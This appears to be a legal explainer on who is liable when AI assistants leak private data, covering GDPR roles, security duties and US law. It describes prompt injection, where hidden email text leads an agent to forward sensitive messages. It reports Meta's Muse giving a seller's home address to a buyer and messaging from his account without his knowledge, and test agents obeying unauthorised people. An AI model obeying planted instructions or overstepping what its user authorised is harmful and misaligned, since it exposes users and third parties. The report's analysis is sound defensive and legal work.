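# Who bears legal liability when an AI assistant leaks a user's private data

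## What is a leak by an AI assistant, and who might have to pay for it?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks for a person and can access that person's private data. It uses a language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text and produces new text in response to what it receives. A leak happens when private data passes through the assistant to someone who has no right to it. The data may be about the user or about a relative, client or colleague, because anyone's mailbox contains a lot of information about other people.

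Who has to pay after a leak depends on data protection law, duties to report breaches, ordinary private law, product liability, and the companies' contracts and insurance policies. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each combine these differently. Who pays also matters for future leaks, since a company that bears the cost of one has a reason to prevent another.

### What an assistant can reach

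Older chatbots, such as the standard version of ChatGPT, wait for a question and answer it. Newer systems, which many writers call agents, run in a loop and keep taking steps while the user does something else, as Sataua (2026) explained in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*. One example is Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026. It runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Gear Live's *Meta’s Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) reports that to use Muse as Meta intends, a person hands over an inbox, a calendar, smart-home accounts and a working payment card. Muse can then send email, fill in web forms, book travel and negotiate bills.

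Memory also increases what an assistant can leak, because many assistants store and later use records of earlier conversations and tasks. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent given access to a credit card immediately has all the past transactions too, and that a user who later withdraws access cannot take back what the agent has already seen. OpenAI's "dots", a rival to Muse, have a setting that stops them sharing memory with ChatGPT. Changing this setting does not automatically delete what the agent received before, though users can ask OpenAI to delete it.

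The other is outside tools, which are services run by other companies that the assistant can call on, such as a search engine or a file store. Whatever a tool sends back is added to the text that the model works from. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, points out that each added tool therefore makes the assistant both more useful and more exposed.

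### How the data gets out

Some leaks have little to do with artificial intelligence. For example, a company may store conversations on a server that somebody has set up wrongly, so strangers can read them. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an open storage container belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026), as well as business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). The data came from real users, but nobody has confirmed that anyone with bad intentions copied it.

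Faults in the program's own code can also cause leaks. In the same month, OpenAI fixed a flaw in the web version of ChatGPT that could have exposed a user's private chats to an attacker if the user opened a shared link. Parameter Labs, which found the flaw, tested only its own accounts, so there were no victims, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026).

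It is not always clear who is at fault for a leak. In July 2026 people found, through Google, at least 200 conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that users had created links to share. Some contained résumés and health details, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. Anthropic said it had given search engines no list of the links, and that they became discoverable only if users posted them in public, Horne (2026) reported in *Ever shared a Claude chat?*. Southern (2026) examined the pages in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* and found that they carried an instruction telling search engines not to list them. But a separate setting on the site kept Google's software from opening the pages, so it could not read the instruction. Both accounts can be true, since users could have posted the links where Google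 found them, and Anthropic's settings could then have failed to keep the pages out of the results.

Planted instructions can also cause leaks, in an attack called prompt injection. An assistant receives both its user's requests and the contents of emails and web pages as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart, so it may carry out a command that someone has hidden in an email. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender whose hidden text directs an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack only works on an assistant that can read private data, take in material from strangers, and send something out. An ordinary email assistant can do all three. Developers have defences that make the attack less likely to succeed, but none that they can rely on alone.

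In April 2026, the security firm Capsule Security found that attackers could use public web forms to extract company data from agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Both companies issued fixes. The entry in the OECD's incident database, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, classes this as actual harm, but software generated that label and the entry names no victim, so it is safer to treat the case as a researchers' demonstration. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another demonstration, from June 2026, in which the security firm LayerX tricked several AI-powered web browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, into giving up login details. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but they are poor evidence of how often criminals use them.

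Finally, an assistant may hand over data with no attacker and no broken component, by misjudging what it should share. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about any of this, Sataua reports. The buyer had brought his wife and daughter, and gave up after 20 minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Robb and the buyer later made amends.

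What Robb had authorised is open to argument. He had entered the address as the pickup location, but says he never gave Muse permission to share it with potential buyers. A seller who enters a pickup address presumably expects some buyer to learn it eventually. But Robb had not agreed to this buyer learning it at this time, and that missing agreement is much harder to identify than an unsecured server.

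Tests suggest that such misjudgements are common when an assistant can publish or send information. Cyberhaven, a data security company, recorded disclosures of confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and its tasks were about publishing, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday use. Leaks have also happened at real companies. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*, describes agents leaving screenshots with sensitive company data in the open. In an academic laboratory test, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, files and lasting memory, and had twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. The failures included disclosing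 sensitive information and obeying people who had no authority over the agent, but there were no outside victims.

One route to a leak can also open another. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, left a database key in its public source code, and researchers at the firm Wiz found it within days. Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the key exposed 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Anyone with the key could also rewrite the posts that thousands of agents were reading and acting on, so a configuration fault made it possible to plant instructions.

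### The possible payers

Nobody can sue an AI assistant, because only a legal person can be a party to a lawsuit. A legal person is a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and owe debts. Li, an actuary, writes that no jurisdiction gives AI agents that status, and that their acts count as the acts of the people or companies behind them. Li cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who reason that software has no intentions, so responsibility falls on whoever stands in the position of its principal, meaning the person or company it acts for. A program also has no bank account from which to pay a judgment.

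That settles that somebody else must answer, and leaves open who. Li says the "owners", which is clear enough for a program on one's own laptop. It is much less clear for Muse, where Robb gave the task and Meta owns the machine, the software and the marketplace. The candidates are these:

- The user, who decides what to connect and what to ask for. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the possible damage grows with the permissions the user has granted.
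- The deployer, a business or public body that puts the assistant to use for its staff or customers. It can limit what the assistant may open, and keep logs of what it did.
- The provider, the company that offers the assistant as a product. It designs the software around the model, including any point at which the assistant must stop and ask.
- The model developer, which trained the language model and can train it to resist planted instructions. Often this is the provider too, as with Meta and Muse.
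- The maker of a connected tool. By February 2026 a review of ClawHub, a marketplace of add-ons for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, had found 341 malicious exploits, which had compromised more than 9,000 installations, Li reports. In a case like that the tool maker and the attacker may be the same person.
- The attacker, who is plainly to blame where there is one, but whom the victim may never identify.

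An insurer may have to pay on behalf of any of the companies. Data protection law classifies the same parties as controllers or processors, depending on who decides how the data are used.

Authors also use different names for the companies involved. Shapira and colleagues use "provider" for the company that supplies the model, while *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes "model providers" from "system providers". That paper examines the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. It argues that agents worsen a problem of "many hands", in which each company knows and controls only part of the system, because they widen the gaps in what the companies know about one another's parts. For a leak, this could mean that the model developer never sees the mailbox, the deployer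 cannot inspect the model, and each can plausibly blame the other.

### What "liable" can mean

People use the word for at least four different burdens, and a company can carry one of them without the others.

The most familiar form of liability is compensation, money paid to the affected person for what the leak did to them. That person usually has to bring a claim and show whatever the particular law requires about fault, harm and the link between them.

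A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule, or ask a court to do so. The fine goes to the state, and the people whose data leaked normally receive none of it.

There is also a duty to report a leak to a regulator, the affected people or both. This duty doesn't require the company to pay the victims, but investigating a leak and writing to thousands of people is expensive, and victims often learn from the letters that they might have a claim.

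Finally, a deployer that has compensated its customers may ask the provider to reimburse it under their contract. The contract may contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses or legal claims. It may also contain a liability cap, which limits how much one party can make the other pay. The affected person has no part in this and may never know which company paid in the end.

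### Ana's tax return

Ana, an invented user, has an assistant that can read and send her email. A stranger sends her a message with planted instructions. The assistant follows them and forwards the stranger her tax return and a message about her brother's illness. Ana then loses 300 dollars to fraud. Her brother loses no money, but the stranger now knows about his health. He never used the assistant or accepted anyone's terms of service.

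The case is not set in a particular country, so that European, British and American rules can apply to it in turn. Its three versions differ in how Ana got the assistant.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the assistant | Consumer subscription | Supplied by Ana's employer | Open-source software that Ana installed herself |
| Price | Ana pays 20 dollars a month | The employer pays 30 dollars a month for each of 2,000 staff | The software is free; Ana pays for use of the model |
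| Deployer | None | The employer | None |
| Provider | The company selling the subscription | The company selling to the employer | No company, only the authors of the software |
| Model developer | The provider or a supplier to it | The provider or a supplier to it | The company that Ana pays |

In version A, the same flaw affects 100,000 users. Ana's subscription costs 240 dollars a year, which is less than she lost. The provider receives 24 million dollars a year from 100,000 such subscriptions. In version B, the employer's contract is worth 60,000 dollars a month, or 720,000 dollars a year.

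The assistant in version C closely resembles OpenClaw, the software that Shapira and colleagues used for their tests. OpenClaw connects a model of the user's choice to messaging channels, memory and tools. They ran their agents on separate machines because OpenClaw, when installed on a personal computer, can by default reach every file, password and service on it. Ana installed her assistant on her own laptop and kept the default settings.

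## Which company does data protection law hold responsible?

Ana's tax return and the message about her brother's illness are personal data, meaning information about a living person who could be identified from it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of such data since 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own version when it left the EU, and the rules on who is responsible are practically the same in both. The United States has no general federal law of this kind.

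The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, which includes reading, storing and sending it. Someone was therefore processing Ana's data when the assistant opened her mail, and again when it forwarded her tax return to the stranger. The law treats that party as either a controller or a processor. The controller has most of the duties and is usually the first party a regulator turns to.

### Who decides, and why that is the test

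Under Article 4(7) of the GDPR, a controller is whoever "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of the processing, meaning why and how it happens. Under Article 4(8), a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between the two and allows the processor to act only on the controller's documented instructions. If two or more parties decide the purposes and means together, Article 26 makes them joint controllers. They must agree who does what, but an affected person can exercise his rights against any of them, whatever they agreed.

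A company can make some decisions about how personal data is processed without becoming a controller. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the EU's national regulators, say the controller decides which data to use, whose data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it. A processor may still choose the software and the detailed security measures. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office likewise left hardware, computing resources and cybersecurity arrangements to the processor in its 2024 consultation paper, *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*.

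A business that uses an AI assistant can be the controller even if another company wrote all the code and is only a processor. The roles don't depend on whose software failed, because most of the GDPR's duties begin long before a leak. Somebody must have a lawful reason to use the data, tell people about it, and collect no more than the task needs, and only the party that decided to use the data can do these things. Basing the roles on that decision also helps the affected person, who can't find out whether the data escaped through the model, the email connection or a setting, and doesn't need to. The controller chose its suppliers, and Article 28(1) allows it to choose only those that offer sufficient guarantees. However, a small business may be held responsible for an assistant it can't inspect.

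According to the ICO, a company's role depends on its real influence over the processing, which a contract does not necessarily settle. A company can also have different roles for different operations. In the 2019 *Fashion ID* case, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a German clothing retailer whose website had a Facebook "Like" button that sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court held that the retailer was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, but not for what Facebook did with them later. For an assistant, each company's role therefore has to be assessed separately for reading mail, keeping memories, training models and sending messages.

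### Version A: Ana's own subscription

In version A, Ana subscribes as a consumer and there is no deployer. The ICO took the view that a company that puts its own model into a consumer chatbot is a controller for much of the processing involved. That reasoning fits an email assistant at least as well. Ana can change a few settings, but the provider decides how long the assistant keeps her mail, which outside tools receive parts of it, and whether to train later models on it.

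The provider could reply that Ana asked for help with her mail, so she decided the purpose and the company only carried it out. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a single errand. But Ana is probably exempt from the GDPR as a private person, for the reasons discussed in version C. If the provider were only her processor, nobody would owe a controller's duties. The law firm Bristows says regulators and courts tend by default to treat the party best placed to protect people as the controller. In version A, that party is the provider.

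The provider is also the controller of the brother's data, although he has never dealt with the provider. He can complain to a regulator and claim compensation under Article 82.

If another company trained the model, that company is probably the provider's processor. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives that role to outside services that receive personal information to carry out part of an agent's task (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 2026). A model developer that also kept the messages to train its next model would be a controller for that training.

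### Version B: the employer's assistant

In version B, Ana's employer decided to give 2,000 people an assistant for its own business purposes and to let the assistant open their mailboxes. That makes the employer the controller and the provider its processor.

The AEPD recommends working out which company is responsible by imagining that people do the job. Its example is an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar and books the transport and the hotel. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do the same work from the same data. The employer is the controller in every case, and the travel agency is its processor. If another company supplies the agent as a service, that company is also a processor and should give the same guarantees as an agency staffed by people.

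The provider needs the employer's authorisation under Article 28(2) before it brings in another processor, such as a separate model developer. If that developer fails in its data protection duties, the provider remains fully liable to the employer under Article 28(4).

Ana is not a controller in version B, because an employee who uses the assistant for her work acts under her employer's authority. Her tax return is a harder case, because the employer has no business reason to process it. An argument that private messages fall outside the employer's purposes would probably fail, because the employer chose to run the assistant across whole mailboxes, and employers know that staff get private mail at work.

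Under Article 28(10), a provider acting as a processor counts as a controller for any processing where it breaks the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means itself. The ICO gives the example of a developer that adapts its model for a client and then wants to train its general model on the data people enter into the adapted one. The ICO regards that training as a different purpose, outside the client's original instructions. If the client is the controller, the developer may train on the data only if the client agrees to transfer it, and the two are then separate controllers.

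If the provider in version B trained its model on staff mail without asking the employer, and the model later repeated the brother's diagnosis to another customer, the provider would be responsible for that leak as controller. Even if the employer had agreed to the training, the provider would be the controller for it under the ordinary definition in Article 4(7).

The provider is still a processor when a stranger's planted instructions cause the leak. It never decided to send Ana's tax return to the stranger and gained nothing from it. It may have breached a processor's own duty under Article 32 to keep the data secure, but Article 28(10), which covers a provider that takes the data for its own purposes, does not cover one whose assistant a stranger has tricked.

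The employer and the provider in version B might instead be joint controllers. The ICO suggested in 2024 that developers and deployers of generative AI will often be joint controllers, particularly where the developer keeps the model closed. It reasoned that the developer's earlier choices partly fix how the system will handle data once a client uses it, and that the client often can't understand or change those choices. Ana's employer can decide which mailboxes the assistant opens, but it can't change how the model reacts to a command hidden in an email. If the two companies were joint controllers, the brother could pursue either of them, and the provider would have all the duties of a controller.

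The law firm Cripps agreed with most of this in *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, but its main worry was how to divide the duties in practice between developers, deployers and the many other companies in the chain. The AEPD classifies the supplier of an agent as a processor, which is simpler and suits suppliers better. Neither text is conclusive, since the British one was a consultation on "emerging thinking" and the Spanish one is general guidance that does not assess any particular use. On the present evidence, controller and processor is the more likely classification for version B, mainly because the employer chooses the purpose.

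### Version C: Ana and the household exemption

In version C, Ana installed free software on her own laptop. A private person can be a controller, so she would have a controller's duties towards her brother if no exemption applied. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts a "purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of the explanatory text at the front of the regulation, gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples.

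The Court of Justice reads the household exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish parish worker had published web pages about her colleagues. The Court held that this was not a household activity, because an unlimited number of people could read the pages. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that using a home security camera that also filmed the street was not a household activity either. Both cases arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which had the same exemption.

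Ana did nothing of that kind. She used a program to deal with her own mail, and it sent two messages to one stranger against her wishes. The exemption depends on the kind of activity, not on how careful the person was, so it probably covers her even though she kept the default settings on software that can read everything on her laptop. That would change if she also ran a freelance business from the same mailbox, since her use would no longer be "purely" personal. The AEPD's guide leaves out domestic use but notes that it may also raise compliance questions.

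If Ana is exempt, no data protection regulator can fine her, and her brother has no claim against her under the GDPR, so he would have to sue her under ordinary private law. The stranger is certainly a controller and certainly breaking the law, but nobody knows who he is.

Data protection law does not hold the software's developers responsible either, because they wrote a program and never received Ana's data. The ICO's list of possible roles for a developer included having no role at all, if the developer has only produced something that others decide to use. Bristows points out that the GDPR regulates the processing of data, while the EU's AI Act regulates the making of tools. Recital 78 of the GDPR says only that authorities should encourage software makers to think about data protection.

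The remaining candidate is the company that Ana pays for use of the model. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. This company receives the text of the message about the brother's illness on its own servers, so the GDPR covers what it does there. It is less clear whether the company is a processor or a controller. It looks like a processor when it answers Ana's requests, but a processor works for a controller, and Ana does not have a controller's duties. The company arguably has only a processor's own duties, such as security, but it could also be a controller because it decides how long to keep her messages and whether to scan them for abuse. It is certainly a controller for anything it keeps for its own purposes.

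The choice may not matter for this leak. The model sent text back to Ana's laptop, and the software there forwarded the messages from her account, so the company disclosed nothing to the stranger. The brother could argue that a model that obeys hidden commands is a security failure, but the security duty concerns the data the company handles, and the company returned its answer to the right person. So the brother probably can't identify anyone to hold responsible for the forwarding under the GDPR. If the model made the same mistake in version A, the provider would be responsible as controller, but in version C Ana runs the software herself.

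### What regulators have said about agents

The GDPR was not written with programs that choose their own steps in mind, and regulators spent much of 2026 explaining how its existing roles apply to them. The AEPD's February guide treats an agent as a means of processing, like any other system a controller might pick, and warns that the word "agentic" alone can create a "technological fog". Lawyers at Covington, writing on the firm's blog Inside Privacy, summarised the guide as holding that technical autonomy does not alter how the GDPR divides responsibility between controllers and processors, which is a fair reading though not the AEPD's own wording. The AEPD also lists shifting all responsibility onto the user or a human supervisor among the threats that organisations should guard against.

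The guide is most useful on connected tools, because an agent can bring in companies that nobody had in mind when the work began. The controller must document where the data go and identify each company involved and its role. Some of the AEPD's examples are clear-cut. A website that gives an agent a shop's opening hours, and cannot tell who is asking, has no role. A translation service that receives personal information to do its work is a processor. A car rental company from which the agent fetches an employee's bill is a controller in its own right. The AEPD also warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf in exchange for access to a service, which would give the user a new controller that he or she never chose.

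The Dutch regulator warned the same month that organisations which deploy highly autonomous agents remain fully accountable for the risks, Inside Privacy reports.

In a January 2026 report on agents, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also listed working out who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain as a new risk. The ICO made clear that the report set out early-stage thinking and was not guidance.

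The regulator took a firmer line in October. It had made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among others, after reports that agents had bypassed protections. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On the same day it opened a call for evidence on agents, which ran until 20 November. The call is not binding, but the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the regulator will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The call contains 30 requests for evidence (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). One is about what developers should tell deployers so that the two can work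 out their roles, which suggests that the regulator has not yet settled the question.

The central finding of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026) was that agents create no new set of data protection requirements in online advertising, and that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent run its campaigns. The ICO added that organisations need evidence about their suppliers' controls and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. That advice would also suit Ana's employer, although the report is about advertisers. By the end of 2026, it was therefore clear in Britain that some organisation is always responsible, but much less clear which one.

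### If the assistant picks its own steps

The law firm Bristows asks who the controller is if an agent decides the purposes and means of processing. It could be the developer, which designed the agent's functions and safeguards, or the deployer, which gave it the task. The firm also asks what happens if one agent built another or gave it the task.

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to sort out her taxes, and it decides by itself to search ten years of mail, open the message about her brother and consult an outside service. It has chosen which data to use, whose data to use and who receives them. The European Data Protection Board reserves those choices for the controller, but no person at any company made them.

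Regulators answer that somebody chose to use a system with that much freedom. An employer that tells a human assistant to sort out a problem, and leaves the details to him, is still the controller. The GDPR also requires a controller to specify its purposes in advance, and the ICO lists among the risks of agents that organisations will define their purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. So a vague instruction looks more like a breach by the controller than a way to stop being the controller. This argument seems right but incomplete, and it is enough to keep the employer responsible in version B.

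It is less convincing on how to divide responsibility between the employer and the provider. The provider decides whether the assistant asks for confirmation before sending a document to a new address, and the employer may not be able to add that step. Bristows thinks the developer will often be best placed to protect people, because it can change the product for everyone at once. But the firm acknowledges the objection that the GDPR regulates data processing, not the development of tools. It mentions joint control as a possible solution, and jokes that this avoids having to answer the question.

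The case law on joint control gives that route some support. In *Fashion ID*, and in a 2018 case about the operator of a Facebook fan page, Facebook's own role as a controller was not in serious doubt, and the Court extended responsibility to the small business that used the platform. With assistants, the argument would extend responsibility the other way, from the business that uses the product to the large company behind it. The Court's broad reading of "jointly" may allow that, but those cases don't decide it.

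The AI Act has a similar problem. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier scholarship found the Act's fixed roles hard to apply to agents. The GDPR's roles suit agents somewhat better because they depend on the facts of each operation and can change from one to the next. But a company then has to determine its role in every operation, and it may not know in advance what the operations will be if the agent picks its tools as it goes.

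### When a regulator can fine the controller for what its processor did

The Court of Justice set out the rule in December 2023, in case C-683/21. Lithuania's health minister had told the National Public Health Centre to acquire a system for monitoring people exposed to Covid, and a private company built a mobile app. Over several weeks in April and May 2020, 3,802 people entered their data in the app. The Centre never completed the purchase because it lacked the money. The Lithuanian regulator fined the Centre 12,000 euros and the company 3,000 euros as joint controllers. The Centre objected that it had neither bought the app nor handled any data.

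The Court held that a body that commissions an app and helps decide the purposes and means of processing data can be a controller even if it processes none itself, unless it expressly objected before the app's release. This easily covers Ana's employer, which bought the assistant.

The Court also held that a regulator may fine a controller only if the controller acted intentionally or negligently. A controller that did not realise it was breaking the GDPR can still be fined if it should have realised, and its managers need not have known about the infringement. On the same basis, the regulator can fine the controller for processing that a processor carried out on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes, handled the data in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements, or handled it in a way to which the controller could not reasonably be considered to have consented.

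If the provider in version B secretly trained on staff mail, it acted for its own purposes, and the regulator should fine the provider, not the employer. The forwarded tax return is a harder case. The employer would say that it never agreed to send tax returns to strangers. The provider would say that the employer switched on a feature that reads and sends mail without asking, and that the assistant did just that. The provider probably has the stronger argument, because the exceptions concern a processor that departs from what the controller arranged, and an assistant's mistake within its permitted functions is not clearly such a departure. But the Court was ruling on a phone app, not a program that takes commands from strangers.

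The regulator would still have to show that the employer was negligent, which depends on how much security the law expects against planted instructions. The judgment does not bind British courts because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

### When the processor pays its own fine

A processor has duties of its own, above all to keep the data secure under Article 32, and a regulator can fine it directly for breaking them. In March 2025 the British regulator fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million, its first fine on a processor under the UK GDPR. Advanced supplies software to the National Health Service and to care providers. In August 2022 attackers got into the systems of its health and care subsidiary through a customer account that had no multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough to log in. They took data about 79,404 people, including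 instructions for entering the homes of 890 people receiving care there. The regulator found gaps in how Advanced used multi-factor authentication, checked for known weaknesses, and installed security updates. It had first proposed a fine of £6.09 million, but reduced it partly because Advanced cooperated with the authorities after the attack.

Capita, an outsourcing company, received a much larger fine in October 2025. In March 2023, attackers stole data about 6.6 million people after an employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Capita's systems raised an alarm within ten minutes, but the company took 58 hours to isolate the computer, against its own target of one hour. The regulator also criticised weak protection of administrators' accounts and too little security testing. It first proposed a fine of £45 million, then reduced it to £14 million. It fined Capita plc £8 million as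 a controller and Capita Pension Solutions £6 million as a processor. The pension company handled records for more than 600 pension schemes, and the theft affected 325 of them.

The provider in version B is in much the same position as Capita Pension Solutions. It holds data for many employers, none of which can see much of what it does, and a single weakness can expose all of them. The Advanced and Capita cases show that a regulator will act directly against a supplier. They are weaker evidence of how a regulator would treat a leak caused by planted instructions, because both companies had neglected ordinary security precautions and neither attack involved an AI assistant.

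The maximum fines also differ by role. Under Article 83, a processor that breaches its security duty faces a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The controller is also responsible for the GDPR's basic principles in Article 5, which include security, and the limits for breaching those are 20 million euros or 4 per cent. For the same leak, Ana's employer therefore faces a percentage limit twice as high as the company that built and runs the assistant, though that company's limit may be higher in euros if its turnover is large enough.

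## How much security does the law expect when planted instructions cannot always be stopped?

The forwarded tax return shows that the assistant's security failed, but that alone does not make anyone liable. European and American law both require adequate security, and security can be adequate even if it sometimes fails. Adequacy is unusually hard to judge for an AI assistant because nobody knows how to stop planted instructions every time, and the companies that sell and buy assistants know this.

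### What Article 32 requires

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk". A company has to consider the protective techniques that exist at the time (the "state of the art"), what they cost, what it does with the data, and how likely and how serious the harm to people would be. The article mentions encryption, the ability to restore lost data and regular testing, but it doesn't require every company to follow a fixed list. The UK's version is the same in substance.

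An assistant with access to a whole mailbox is at the risky end of this scale. Criminals can use a tax return for fraud, and the GDPR gives extra protection to health data such as the message about Ana's brother. The assistant therefore needs stronger precautions than a tool that summarises public web pages.

The duty begins when the company starts to use the data. A company can therefore breach Article 32 without a leak, and a leak alone does not prove that the company breached Article 32.

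### Who has to prove that security was adequate

In July 2019 the media reported that attackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that data about millions of people had appeared on the internet. Many of them sued the agency, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data* (2023). One claimant, VB, sought compensation for her fear that her data might be misused, which raised a separate question about what counts as damage. The EU's Court of Justice gave judgment in her case, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), in December 2023.

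The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. Article 32 requires measures appropriate to the risk, which implies that some risk will remain. But the Court also held that when someone sues a controller for compensation, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, so VB did not have to identify the flaw in the agency's security.

National courts must examine the substance of the security measures, according to the commentary on the case in *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024). A written security policy is not enough if the company never applied it. To escape liability for a leak caused by a criminal, the controller must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides, had described this as liability for presumed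 fault, according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023).

A month later, in case C-687/21, the Court applied similar reasoning to a human mistake. Staff at a German electronics shop had handed one customer's paperwork to another, who had jumped the queue. The Court held that this mistake alone did not prove that the shop's measures were inadequate. The ruling is a useful comparison for leaks caused by an assistant's misjudgement rather than by an attacker.

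The burden of proof matters a great deal for Ana's brother because he cannot find out how the assistant works. In version A, the provider would need to produce its test results, its permission settings and its reasons for choosing them. In version B, the employer must prove that the measures were appropriate, although the provider holds most of the evidence. Article 28 requires a processor to give the controller the information it needs to show compliance, so the employer should ask for it before a leak. British courts may take both judgments into account.

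### "Reasonable" security in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, polices data security under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives its customers if it promises security that it doesn't provide. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

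In a 2014 statement, the FTC said that it does not require perfect security and that a breach does not by itself show that a company broke the law. This is close to the European position, except that the FTC has to prove that security was unreasonable.

In 2015 a federal appeals court described the unfairness test as weighing the probability and size of the harm against the cost of stronger security. The case involved the Wyndham hotel group, whose systems hackers had broken into three times in 2008 and 2009. The court added that, at least after the second attack, Wyndham should have known that a court might find its practices unfair. In 2018 another appeals court set aside an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without saying what the company had to do.

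California requires businesses to protect certain kinds of personal information with reasonable security suited to the nature of the information. New York's law describes what a reasonable security programme includes, such as assessing risks, testing controls and choosing capable service providers. Ohio gives companies a defence against some private claims if they follow a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The Frontier Model Forum considers these frameworks still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent, but notes that models fail in unpredictable ways that older security methods were not designed for. An assistant could therefore run on a network that meets such a framework and still follow instructions planted in a stranger's email.

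LLRX's *Prompt Injection*, an article for lawyers, quotes Anthropic's strong advice against using its browser extension to handle sensitive information. Under these rules, such a warning helps a company accused of deception. It helps less against a charge of unfairness, because Ana's brother never saw it and could not have kept his message out of her mailbox.

### How often planted instructions still work

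Developers test their models against planted instructions and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's own tests of Astra, the model behind its dots agents, against instructions hidden in outside material. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for an earlier model. About one attack in 476 succeeded, compared with one in 27 for the earlier model.

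TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) identifies the earlier model as GPT-5.6 Sol. Only about 0.05 per cent of attacks typed directly into the chat worked on Sol. Attacks that arrive in other people's messages, the kind an email assistant is exposed to, succeed more often.

OpenAI generated the attacks with an automated attacker, and it also uses such an attacker in training, so the test may somewhat overstate Astra's resistance. An outside firm, Gray Swan, ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

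Anthropic has reported lower rates. After 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent against the older Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. No attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes that model as the company's most robust so far on the outside test. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures may come from different sets of attacks, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two companies.

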